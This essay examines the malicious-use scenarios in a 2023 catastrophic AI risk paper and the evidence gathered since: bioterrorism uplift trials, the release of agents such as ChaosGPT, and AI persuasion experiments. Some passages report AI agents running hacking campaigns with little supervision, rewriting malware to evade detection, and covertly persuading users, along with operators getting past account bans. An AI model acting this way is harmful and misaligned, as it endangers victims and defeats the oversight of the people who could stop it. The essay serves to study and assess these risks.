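# Malicious-use scenarios in "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" (2023)

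## What the paper argues about malicious use

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* surveys how artificial intelligence could cause large-scale disasters. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization in San Francisco. The first version appeared on June 21, 2023, and the sixth on October 9. The paper uses stories and a simplified style because it is meant for a wide audience, according to its first footnote. Public interest was high at the time. A press notice in The Decoder, *The four categories of catastrophic AI risks* (2023), mentioned the paper alongside that year's US Senate hearings on AI and an open letter that called for a halt to training.

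Hendrycks and his co-authors sort catastrophic AI risks by cause. In malicious use, people intentionally use AI to cause large-scale harm. In an "AI race", the cause is structural, because competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems. Organizational risks are accidental. The risk from "rogue AIs", systems that people fail to control, comes from within the systems themselves.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* credits this scheme to Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), which lists four ways for an AI system to become dangerous: on purpose, by mistake, through its environment, or independently. The *Overview* adapts the scheme loosely. Yampolskiy's environmental causes are events such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in the hardware, while the *Overview* uses that category for economic and military competition. The two works are closer on deliberate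 harm. Yampolskiy thought an AI made malevolent on purpose would be the hardest kind to defend against, since its designer can also build in every other fault. Yampolskiy's taxonomy was also the starting point for the list of causes in *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks.

Malicious use has since become a standard heading. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It counts cyberattacks as malicious use, while the 2023 paper treats them mainly as part of the AI race. Its malicious-use chapter also does not cover concentration of power, which the 2023 paper includes under that heading.

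"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" opens its section on malicious use with a real terrorist attack and then describes four dangers. Terrorists might use AI to develop biological weapons. People might release destructive AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal by taking a series of actions on their own; an early example in the paper is ChaosGPT, a 2023 experiment. Persuasive AI might spread so many tailored falsehoods that people no longer share a picture of reality. Finally, governments or companies might use AI to entrench their power to the point of lock-in, where nobody can any longer change something such as one group's rule or one set of values. Only bioterrorism is illustrated with a fictional story, which is about a leaked model. The section ends with four suggestions and a short "positive vision".

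### The Tokyo subway attack

On March 20, 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. Hendrycks and his co-authors use the attack to show that some groups are willing to kill indiscriminately. They give the toll as 13 dead and 5,800 "seriously injured", but 5,800 is not the correct figure for serious injuries.

Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, in *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, reports 13 deaths and more than 5,800 injuries. But the agency counts everyone who received payments under a victims' relief law, and it does not grade the injuries by severity. Byers (2014), in *Deliberate chemical attack*, reports 54 people severely injured, 980 moderately affected, and over 5,000 who sought medical help. The paper's own source for Aum, Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, reports 12 deaths, just under 3,800 injured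 and nearly 1,000 in hospital. Even if "seriously" injured includes the moderate cases, the paper overstates the number more than fivefold.

Not all of the milder cases were trivial. In *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors*, Sugiyama, Matsuoka and colleagues (2020) analyzed questionnaires from 747 survivors, completed five to fourteen years after the attack. Between 60% and 80% reported eye symptoms, and 35% had a post-traumatic stress response. The respondents were only 12% of all survivors, and people with lasting complaints may well have been the most likely to respond.

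The paper also gives the cult's motive as bringing about the end of the world. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, did preach a coming Armageddon, but according to Japan's Ministry of Justice, in *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, he ordered the attack to prevent an impending police raid. Olson likewise describes a pre-emptive strike on the police. Aum is therefore a weaker example of people who want everyone dead. The case may still strengthen the general worry about malicious use, because a group with a fairly ordinary aim, staying out of prison, chose a weapon capable of causing mass casualties.

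Aum's biological attacks matter more for the argument about AI. The cult had perhaps $1.5 billion and its own laboratories, and it attempted several biological attacks between 1990 and 1995. Olson found no reports of injuries from any of them, and suggests this was partly because the cult recruited few biological scientists. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that AI could supply the missing expertise. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources, such as the internet. The main concern is uplift for novices, who have little or no laboratory experience.

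### When one actor decides for everyone

Before turning to four specific dangers, "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" argues that when many people hold a dangerous capability, a single one of them can cause a disaster, and that person need not be malicious. For example, a research team may want to publish a model with biological research skills because it could speed up medicine. Even if every other team with a similar model thinks the risk is too great, the least cautious team's decision to publish determines the outcome for all of them.

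The kind of publication at issue is an open-weight release, which lets anyone download, run and modify a model's trained parameters. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls these releases irreversible because users can copy and redistribute the model without the developer's knowledge. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks later wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls it irresponsible to release the weights of models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction.

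The 2023 paper makes this argument in words only, but a mathematical version already existed. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider *N* agents who all want the common good. Each one estimates the value of some step, such as publishing a discovery, and takes it if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain independent random errors. Suppose the true value is negative, so that nobody should act, and each agent has probability *p* of wrongly judging it positive. The chance that everyone holds back is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one agent goes ahead is

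*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the true value is −1, each agent errs about 16% of the time, and with four agents the probability *P* that at least one errs is about one half. This happens even though no agent in the model is selfish or biased, because the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which tends to be too high when there are many estimates.

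If 100 independent groups each have a 1% chance of releasing a dangerous model, the chance that none does is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one release. With ten groups, that chance would be 9.6%. To bring it down to 1% with 100 groups, each group would have to cut its chance of release to about 0.01%.

This result depends heavily on the groups deciding independently. Real groups read the same safety tests, answer to some of the same laws and watch the same competitors. Suppose that in nine situations out of ten no group would release, and that in the tenth, under heavy competition, each has a 10% chance of doing so. The average is still 1% per group, but the chance of at least one release falls from 63% to about 10%, because all the releases happen in that one situation. Shared pressures can also increase the risk by raising *p* for every group at once when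 one release tempts rivals to follow. The groups will also differ in how careful they are. If 99 would never release and one has a 63% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one release is still 63%. The number of developers is therefore a poor guide to the risk without some idea of how the least cautious one behaves.

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, shows both the effect and its limits. OpenAI withheld the full version for fear of misuse and released smaller ones in stages. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes two replications by students. A student at the Technical University of Munich chose not to publish, while a group at Brown University published, partly to prove that replication was feasible. Other developers copied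 OpenAI's caution, so the decisions were clearly not independent. It is also unclear whether publishing was a mistake. OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use by August, and Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model held back work on countermeasures more than replication.

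The arithmetic also leaves out what attackers could get without the release. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this by letting each actor find an adequate substitute at a rate *λ* per year. After *t* years the actor still lacks one with probability e^(−*λt*), and release adds that fraction of the model's usefulness. At Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated adversaries, 0.95 per year, the fraction after one year is 39%. For an opportunist with no other route it is close to 100%. Release therefore adds most for people with few resources of their own, provided they can make use of the model. (Commey also assumes independence, and acknowledges that this rules out common shocks.)

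A release leads to catastrophe only if someone then uses the model to do mass harm they could not otherwise have done. The probability of catastrophe is therefore the 63% multiplied by the chance of such use, which Hendrycks and his co-authors do not estimate.

### Wide access and tight control

A government could try to reduce two quantities in the formula, the number of groups holding a dangerous model and the probability that any one of them releases it. Bostrom and colleagues concentrate on the second. They propose that agents pool their reasoning, discount their own optimism, or defer to a vote or an institution. They cite as a precedent the moratorium on recombinant DNA research that American microbiologists agreed to in 1974, which held until the Asilomar conference drew up guidelines the following February.

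Norms like these depend on goodwill, which terrorists lack. National laws bind more people, but they can recreate the problem among countries, where the most permissive one decides. Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own position, which is that a strict rule of conformity might have prevented some unilateral acts that look good in retrospect, such as Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. They answer that people may remember the successes better, and that a wider electorate might have sided with Ellsberg. I find it hard to see how the historical record could settle the first point.

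<br>

The objection applies to AI too, because controls strict enough to stop a reckless laboratory could also shield a government from dissent. Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish bottom-up misuse, by individuals or small groups, from top-down misuse, by governments or corporations that want to entrench their own power. Wide access to powerful AI makes bottom-up misuse more likely, while tight control makes top-down misuse more likely. A government frightened of terrorism might turn to intense surveillance and reserve AI for a trusted minority, which they warn could end in a permanent totalitarian regime. The fourth danger they describe is thus partly a product of the remedies for the other three. Persuasive AI could serve both kinds of misuse, since many people could use it to spread falsehoods and a few could use it to control what everyone hears.

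"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" suggests stronger biosecurity, restricted access to dangerous systems, research on detecting misuse, and legal liability for developers of general-purpose AI. These proposals include structured access, which means offering a model only through a controlled service that can limit, screen and monitor its use, and strict liability, which is legal responsibility for harm without proof of negligence.

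In the paper's "positive vision", no individual or small group could cause a catastrophe with AI. Extremely dangerous systems would either not exist or be controlled by a democratically accountable body with strong checks and balances. Monitoring would be limited to the minimum needed to make the risks negligible, and nobody could use it to suppress dissent. The paper does not explain what should give way if these conditions conflict. They might conflict because, if 100 groups were capable of causing a catastrophe, each would have to be extraordinarily reliable for the risk to be negligible, and ensuring that could require a great deal of monitoring.

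### Scenarios without probabilities

Hendrycks and his co-authors present their method as ordinary risk management, in which they ask "what could go wrong?" in advance. They acknowledge that some of the catastrophes they describe are more likely than others and that some are mutually exclusive. They do not give dates or probabilities for the malicious-use scenarios.

Scenarios without deadlines are reasonable for planning, since people can prepare for a risk without predicting when it will occur, but they are hard to evaluate. The absence of an AI-assisted pandemic by December 2026 does not refute a scenario that had no deadline, and a run of smaller incidents does not show that a catastrophic one is coming. A vivid scenario can also seem more likely than it is, even though a sequence of events is never more probable than its least probable event.

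Researchers can check the paper's premises and examples. They can measure whether AI gives novices real help with bioterrorism, how long AI agents pursue a harmful goal without help, and how much a conversation with a chatbot shifts someone's opinion. Concentration of power is harder to test, because a regime that looks permanent may still fall, and by the time anyone could be sure it was permanent, it would be too late to prevent it.

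## Bioterrorism: the leaked-model story and the evidence since

In the paper's bioterrorism story, a biotechnology startup builds an AI model for bioengineering and shares it with approved researchers. Within weeks, someone leaks the full model online. An extremist group has tried for years to make a lethal virus but lacked the expertise. With the leaked model, it designs the virus, obtains the materials and learns how to produce large quantities. The virus spreads unnoticed for months and kills millions. Hendrycks and colleagues keep the story vague to avoid inspiring anyone.

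This scenario requires a capable model to leave its developer's control, AI to replace the expertise the group lacks, the group to obtain materials and equipment, and the defense to come too late. The model could leak, or a single incautious developer could publish it deliberately. On the speed of defense, Hendrycks and colleagues cite the omicron variant of COVID-19, which infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. Most research since 2023 has been about expertise.

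### Ten times more people, ten times the risk?

Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. They write that the risk of an engineered pandemic is proportional to that number, so if AI assistants multiplied it by ten or a hundred, the risk would grow by the same factor.

The expected number of successful attacks over some period is

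*A* = *N* × *i* × *s*,

where *N* is the number of people with access to the means, *i* the share of them who intend an attack, and *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds. *A* is proportional to *N* only if *i* and *s* stay the same as *N* grows.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100,000 of the original 30,000 people wants to carry out an attack and that an attempt succeeds 10% of the time. Then *A* is 0.03. Now suppose AI adds 270,000 people, making the group ten times as large. If the newcomers are just like the original group, *A* also rises tenfold, to 0.3. If they are just as unlikely to want to carry out an attack but succeed only 1% of the time, they add 0.027, and *A* less than doubles, to 0.057.

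The claim of proportionality could also be too optimistic, because years of training and employment may filter out some dangerous people. If one newcomer in 10,000 wanted an attack and succeeded 10% of the time, the total would be 2.73 expected attacks, or 91 times the original. AI might also help the original 30,000. Doubling their success rate would add 0.03 expected attacks, slightly more than the 270,000 newcomers would add if they were less competent and no more likely to want an attack than the original group.

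Forecasters have tended to expect the risk of a human-caused outbreak to grow less than proportionally with the uplift from AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they judged that the risk would about double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. A smaller increase in risk makes sense if some of those outbreaks would come from accidents or from people who don't need AI.

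"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" also argues that AI could make weapons deadlier. Its best-known example is a 2022 experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidates. Some were known chemical weapons, so the predictions had some value. But the experiment is weak evidence about pandemics, because the candidates were computer-generated structures whose toxicity was predicted rather than measured, and because chemicals do not spread from person to person.

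### Novices in the laboratory

Early studies found little uplift. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage over the internet. It also describes a RAND exercise in which attack plans written with AI were no more viable than those written without it. But models improved quickly, and by early 2025 an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was still unknown whether a novice could turn such answers into laboratory work.

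In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that model part of a virologist's work. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

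Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. A difference this small could easily arise by chance (*P* = 0.759), but with so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have more than doubled the rate or cut it by about three quarters.

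In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further before they failed, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of them completed the step. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none. Both groups, though, rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

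One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The author also values the trial for showing what novices can do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. With only the internet, five of 76 novices completed the core tasks, a low rate but not zero. These novices also had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which the extremists in the story would have to obtain for themselves. However, the novices had eight weeks, while the extremists had been working for years.

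The models caused some of the failures. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND went back to the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines a task in which participants first chose materials and a method, which needed no manual skill, and then did the work by hand. The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, a success rate of 41% at the manual stage. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, which implied a rate of 21% and made lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle.

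If the others had done as well with good advice as the 29 did, about 25 of the 60 people who reached this stage would have succeeded instead of 12. They might not have, because the 29 may have been the more able participants. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and answer badly written questions better. The researchers expect that future trials could show greater uplift. That is plausible, but this was one task among several, and a novice with better advice on it could still fail at the next.

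### Why novices do better on a computer

Experiments done entirely on a computer show a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The AI models were of about the same generation as those in the Active Site trial. The paper reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, but that figure is a ratio of odds (right answers divided by wrong ones). Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times as high.

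Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, so this does not mean the novices had become experts. The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, which suggests that the novices did not make full use of them.

The 17% accuracy helps reconcile the two trials. It is a large improvement on 5%, but someone who is wrong five times out of six will struggle with a project in which many steps must succeed in a row. Laboratory work also requires a novice to recognize which questions to ask, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave participants the questions.

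Trials by AI developers tend to be smaller. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial comparing how well the company's Beam model and another developer's model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan a biological attack. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. The comparison with Kimi K3 is still sensible because it tests what Beam's release would add.

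### The argument over tacit knowledge

Early sceptics said a chatbot could offer nothing a search engine did not. Jasper Götting of SecureBio disagrees in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, saying there is a stark difference between asking one question and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". Zhang and colleagues' results support him, since their control group could search the internet freely and still did much worse.

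Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) made a more careful criticism in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They reviewed the existing studies and found them to be at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in their methods and transparency. The Active Site trial, whose main result favors the sceptics, addresses much of this criticism because it was randomized and its main analysis was preregistered.

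The sceptics' strongest remaining argument concerns tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan that took five years to produce a weapon, even though the institute that designed it had supplied detailed protocols and samples. The designers had to come and work alongside the staff, and adapting the process to the site then took three more years. Ouagrham-Gormley adds that some knowledge belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up. Novices also cannot tell when an AI model's advice is wrong, a problem that many participants in the Active Site trial had.

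In October 2026, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak replied in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They say that the term covers very different skills. People can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier but argue that the simplest route to causing harm does not require it. They note that US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022.

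The disagreement is about how much skill the easiest dangerous project would need, and nobody can settle that in public without publishing something close to instructions. The Soviet example involves industrial-scale production, which a small group might not need. But a biology degree does not show that its holder could complete a long project alone, and about 93% of the novices with only the internet failed at the core tasks. SecureBio employs several of the people who wrote the Zhang study, as well as people who wrote the reanalysis and this reply, so these three sources are not fully independent.

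Automation could also weaken the barrier. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of computer-based biology tasks for AI agents, includes a laboratory check in which a model wrote a working procedure and ran it on a robot. A user with access to such equipment needs less manual skill, but someone still has to notice when the results are wrong.

### People who already have training

According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, people with some university biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. This matters for the formula because better odds for a few capable people can outweigh a large number of incompetent ones.

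Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, describes a trial in which PhD-level biologists with no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the six who had only the internet, but their protocols still averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the best had two. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat an average below 1.8 as notable.

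In another of the company's trials, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Expert graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Specialists, by contrast, could consistently produce largely feasible scenarios. These small trials tested only written plans, with the model's safeguards removed, and suggest that AI was still a poor substitute for specialist knowledge. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute also found limits in the models it tested, which had become better at biology questions but still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish.

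Evidence about real users is scarcer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of biological research with Claude that could support weapons development. The users were working scientists who had evaded the company's regional restrictions, and several had state support. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, and the same work could also lead to vaccines or medicines.

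Claude's contribution varied. In one case the safety filters blocked the original requests, and in another they limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In a third, the newer Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. Work in the last two cases went largely unimpeded because Anthropic had designed its filters to keep novices away from known weapons of mass destruction, not to stop professionals from studying new compounds. A search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic says it does not take the five cases as evidence of an imminent threat from biological weapons made with Claude's help.

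Unlike the extremists in the story, these scientists have skills, institutions and, in some cases, laboratories with dangerous pathogens, but nobody has shown that they want to hurt anyone. The cases fit concerns about state programs better than concerns about terrorists, whom Hendrycks and colleagues considered the more significant risk. Still, Anthropic can observe only people who use its own services, so its report would not include a group running a leaked model on the group's own computers. The absence of extremists from the five cases is therefore only weak evidence that there are none.

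### The biosecurity suggestions

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest closer scrutiny and access controls for AI models with biological capabilities. Some developers have adopted such controls voluntarily. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of September 1 describes a single model offered in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has safeguards that block certain biology tasks, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. After the five cases, the company concluded that filters alone cannot separate good uses from bad ones, and that the most advanced biological capabilities should go only to users it has vetted.

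A single company's controls have limits. In one of the five cases, the operator of a banned service returned within days and later sent sensitive requests to more permissive models. Gounder (2026) objects in *Anthropic report* that no legal safeguards back up these voluntary measures. Specialized biology tools, which are more like the model in the story, may be harder to control than chatbots. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* considers self-regulation less likely to succeed for them. It also warns that a realistic safety test could be too dangerous to run, because it might require creating a new virus to find out how harmful it is.

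The startup's access controls in the story failed when the model leaked. This supports another of the paper's suggestions, to remove biological data from the training of general-purpose models or remove the skills afterwards. Anthropic's two-form release instead leaves the capability in the model and uses safeguards to restrict it. A thief who copied the model could leave external filters behind, but could not easily recover knowledge that the model never had. However, removal also deprives legitimate users of that knowledge, and it makes no sense for a model whose purpose is biology. For the startup's model, better security against theft would have mattered more.

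Screening DNA orders limits access to materials, so it can help whichever AI model an attacker uses. The 2023 paper mentions screening as an existing defense that newer equipment could weaken, but does not include it in its suggestions. In September 2026 Gounder still saw gaps in DNA screening and in US federal rules on risky research. A policy analysis covered in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) concludes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that governments mostly have to deter state programs.

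The remaining suggestions are meant to limit an outbreak once it has begun. They include monitoring wastewater for pathogens, disinfecting air with far-ultraviolet light and improving protective equipment. Early detection is valuable because infections can grow exponentially. If they doubled every five days, an outbreak found 25 days sooner would be one thirty-second of the size. Early detection would be especially useful against the virus in the story, which spreads for months before anyone notices, provided that monitoring can recognize an unfamiliar pathogen and officials act on the warning. The same defenses would help against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents, so they are worth having even if the sceptics are right about AI.

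## Released AI agents and persuasive AI

In the paper's second scenario, an attacker gives an AI agent a harmful goal and lets it run without supervision. Hendrycks and colleagues give one real example, ChaosGPT, which an anonymous developer launched in April 2023.

ChaosGPT was a modified version of Auto-GPT, a program that makes a language model prompt itself repeatedly to work through a task in steps. The developer gave it five goals: destroy humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos and destruction, control people through manipulation, and become immortal. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, it could browse the web, save files, run code and communicate with other agents. It searched Google for the most destructive weapon and found the Soviet "Tsar" bomb of 1961. It then generated a plan to gain influence by legal means first,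 and began posting on Twitter. The project stopped within weeks.

Hendrycks and colleagues make ChaosGPT sound more dangerous than it was. They write that the project began a month after the release of GPT-4 and "bypassed the AI's safety filters", which implies that it ran on GPT-4 without safeguards. The Decoder reports that ChaosGPT ran on the older GPT-3.5, through OpenAI's official service. Other reports from the time describe a helper agent that withheld what ChaosGPT asked for, so at least some of the safeguards seem to have worked.

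### Who would release a destructive agent?

The paper first names accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible and oppose restrictions on it, as a group that might release dangerous AI agents. It cites Google co-founder Larry Page and the AI scientists Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton as evidence that such views are common among leading figures. Schmidhuber predicts that humans "will not remain the crown of creation" in the long run. Page has called it "speciesist" for humans to keep control over AI. Sutton argues that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that "we should not resist succession".

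None of these statements expresses a wish to release an agent that attacks people. Someone can accept that AI will eventually replace humanity and still want the change to be slow and peaceful. But these views could contribute to the danger if people who oppose restrictions publish powerful models that others misuse, or if people who welcome AI successors don't help stop an agent that is already loose.

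Hendrycks and colleagues also note that sociopaths and psychopaths make up about 3% of the population. That would be 240 million of the world's eight billion people, and hardly any of them ever attempt mass murder, so the figure is little help in estimating how many people would release a destructive agent. Workers who lose their livelihoods to automation are a more specific worry, since some might want revenge, but resentment is also far more common than mass violence.

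The paper predicts that some people who grow attached to chatbots will demand rights or independence for their AI companions, but these people would mean no harm. Freeing a companion would be dangerous only if it then caused harm on its own, a risk the paper discusses under "rogue AIs".

The list omits spies, extortionists and political activists, who now make the most visible use of harmful agents. They want secrets, money or influence, so they have good reason to keep their agents under control.

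### What agents could do by 2026

Hendrycks and colleagues called ChaosGPT "merely a warning" because it could not make successful long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. By 2026, agents could hack computers and sustain long operations. In most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, AI agents carried out or coordinated much of the work. Some ran for hours or days with little supervision, against several victims at once. One espionage group's agents used saved notes to resume a campaign where they had left off.

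Small groups and individuals benefited too. One activist working alone targeted 42 organizations and broke into at least 14. Two members of a group that targeted about 50 organizations were undergraduates. None of these cyber cases involved Anthropic's most capable models.

It is less clear whether a released agent could survive. One Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products detected its malware and rewrite the malware if so. This kept the group's tools in use, but the agents still needed access to a model. Anthropic could cut off that access by banning accounts, although some operators got around bans by stealing access from its customers. The lone activist worked this way for a month. An agent running on an open-weight model would have no account to ban, but it would still need computers, and their owners could shut them down if they noticed it.

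People also made the most important decisions, including which targets to attack and how to profit from what the agents had stolen, which they reviewed themselves. Anthropic says that greater autonomy made operations faster and cheaper but not necessarily more harmful, since people directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions.

There appears to be no public case of anyone deliberately leaving a capable agent running with a goal of mass destruction. This is limited reassurance, because a private experiment with an open-weight model could go unnoticed. The closest example of an agent left to run on its own was a fleet of thirteen agents that collected publicly available material on a schedule, including US military and government pages. The scenario now depends less on whether agents can do damage than on whether anyone wants to release one and whether it could keep running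 despite attempts to stop it.

### How persuasive AI might divide a society

Persuasive AI is the paper's third danger, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways it could do harm. One is through volume, because AI could write falsehoods tailored to each reader and talk to millions of people at once without pause.

Another risk is misplaced trust. People already pay for chatbots marketed as friends and lovers. Whoever controls such a chatbot could exploit the user's affection and everything the user has told it.

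AI could also put trusted information under the control of a few. This could happen if only a handful of companies were able to build the best systems, or if so many falsehoods circulated that people relied on a small number of authorities. A government could offer an AI fact-checker that corrected most errors but lied about human rights violations. Even an honest fact-checker could make the public dependent on it, which would be dangerous if it failed or was hacked.

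The worst outcome would be the loss of "consensus reality", people's shared picture of the world. People who never knew whom to trust might believe only their own group and become unable to cooperate on common problems. To cause this, AI would have to change minds, reach a large part of the population, and make people's beliefs diverge. Most research so far is about changing minds.

### Persuasion experiments

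In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants. People rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to a model that was trying to change their view. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) puts the average effect at around 10 points on a 100-point scale.

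*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the preprint of the same study, reports that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. Models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information. Adapting arguments to a person's attitudes and demographics added little, which counts against the emphasis on personalized disinformation in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. AI may contribute more to persuasion by making conversation inexpensive than by profiling people psychologically.

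In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could be more persuasive than skilled people. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

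Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, AI moved opinion by about 13 points, debaters by 8.3, canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary members of the public by 4.7. When 43 of the debaters returned after practicing against the AI, they reached 9.7 points. The AI's advantage disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. It had been writing 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54.

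Speed seems to matter because it lets AI make more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted version about 12. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted the change in opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). This supports the concern about volume in the paper, because a persuader can benefit from making more claims even if they are inaccurate.

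AI also changed behavior. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking with AI raised donations by about 21 pence, and talking with a canvasser raised them by about 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) likewise reports sizable effects on political behavior.

Most of the change in opinion faded, however. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, and among the 2,782 who responded, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. For donations, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect about four and a half months later. A single conversation can therefore have a small effect months later, but lasting influence on a large scale would probably require repeated contact.

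### Getting people to listen

All these participants had agreed to take part in a study, and the political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Outside a study, most people can ignore a chatbot that argues about politics.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a more realistic form of exposure by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

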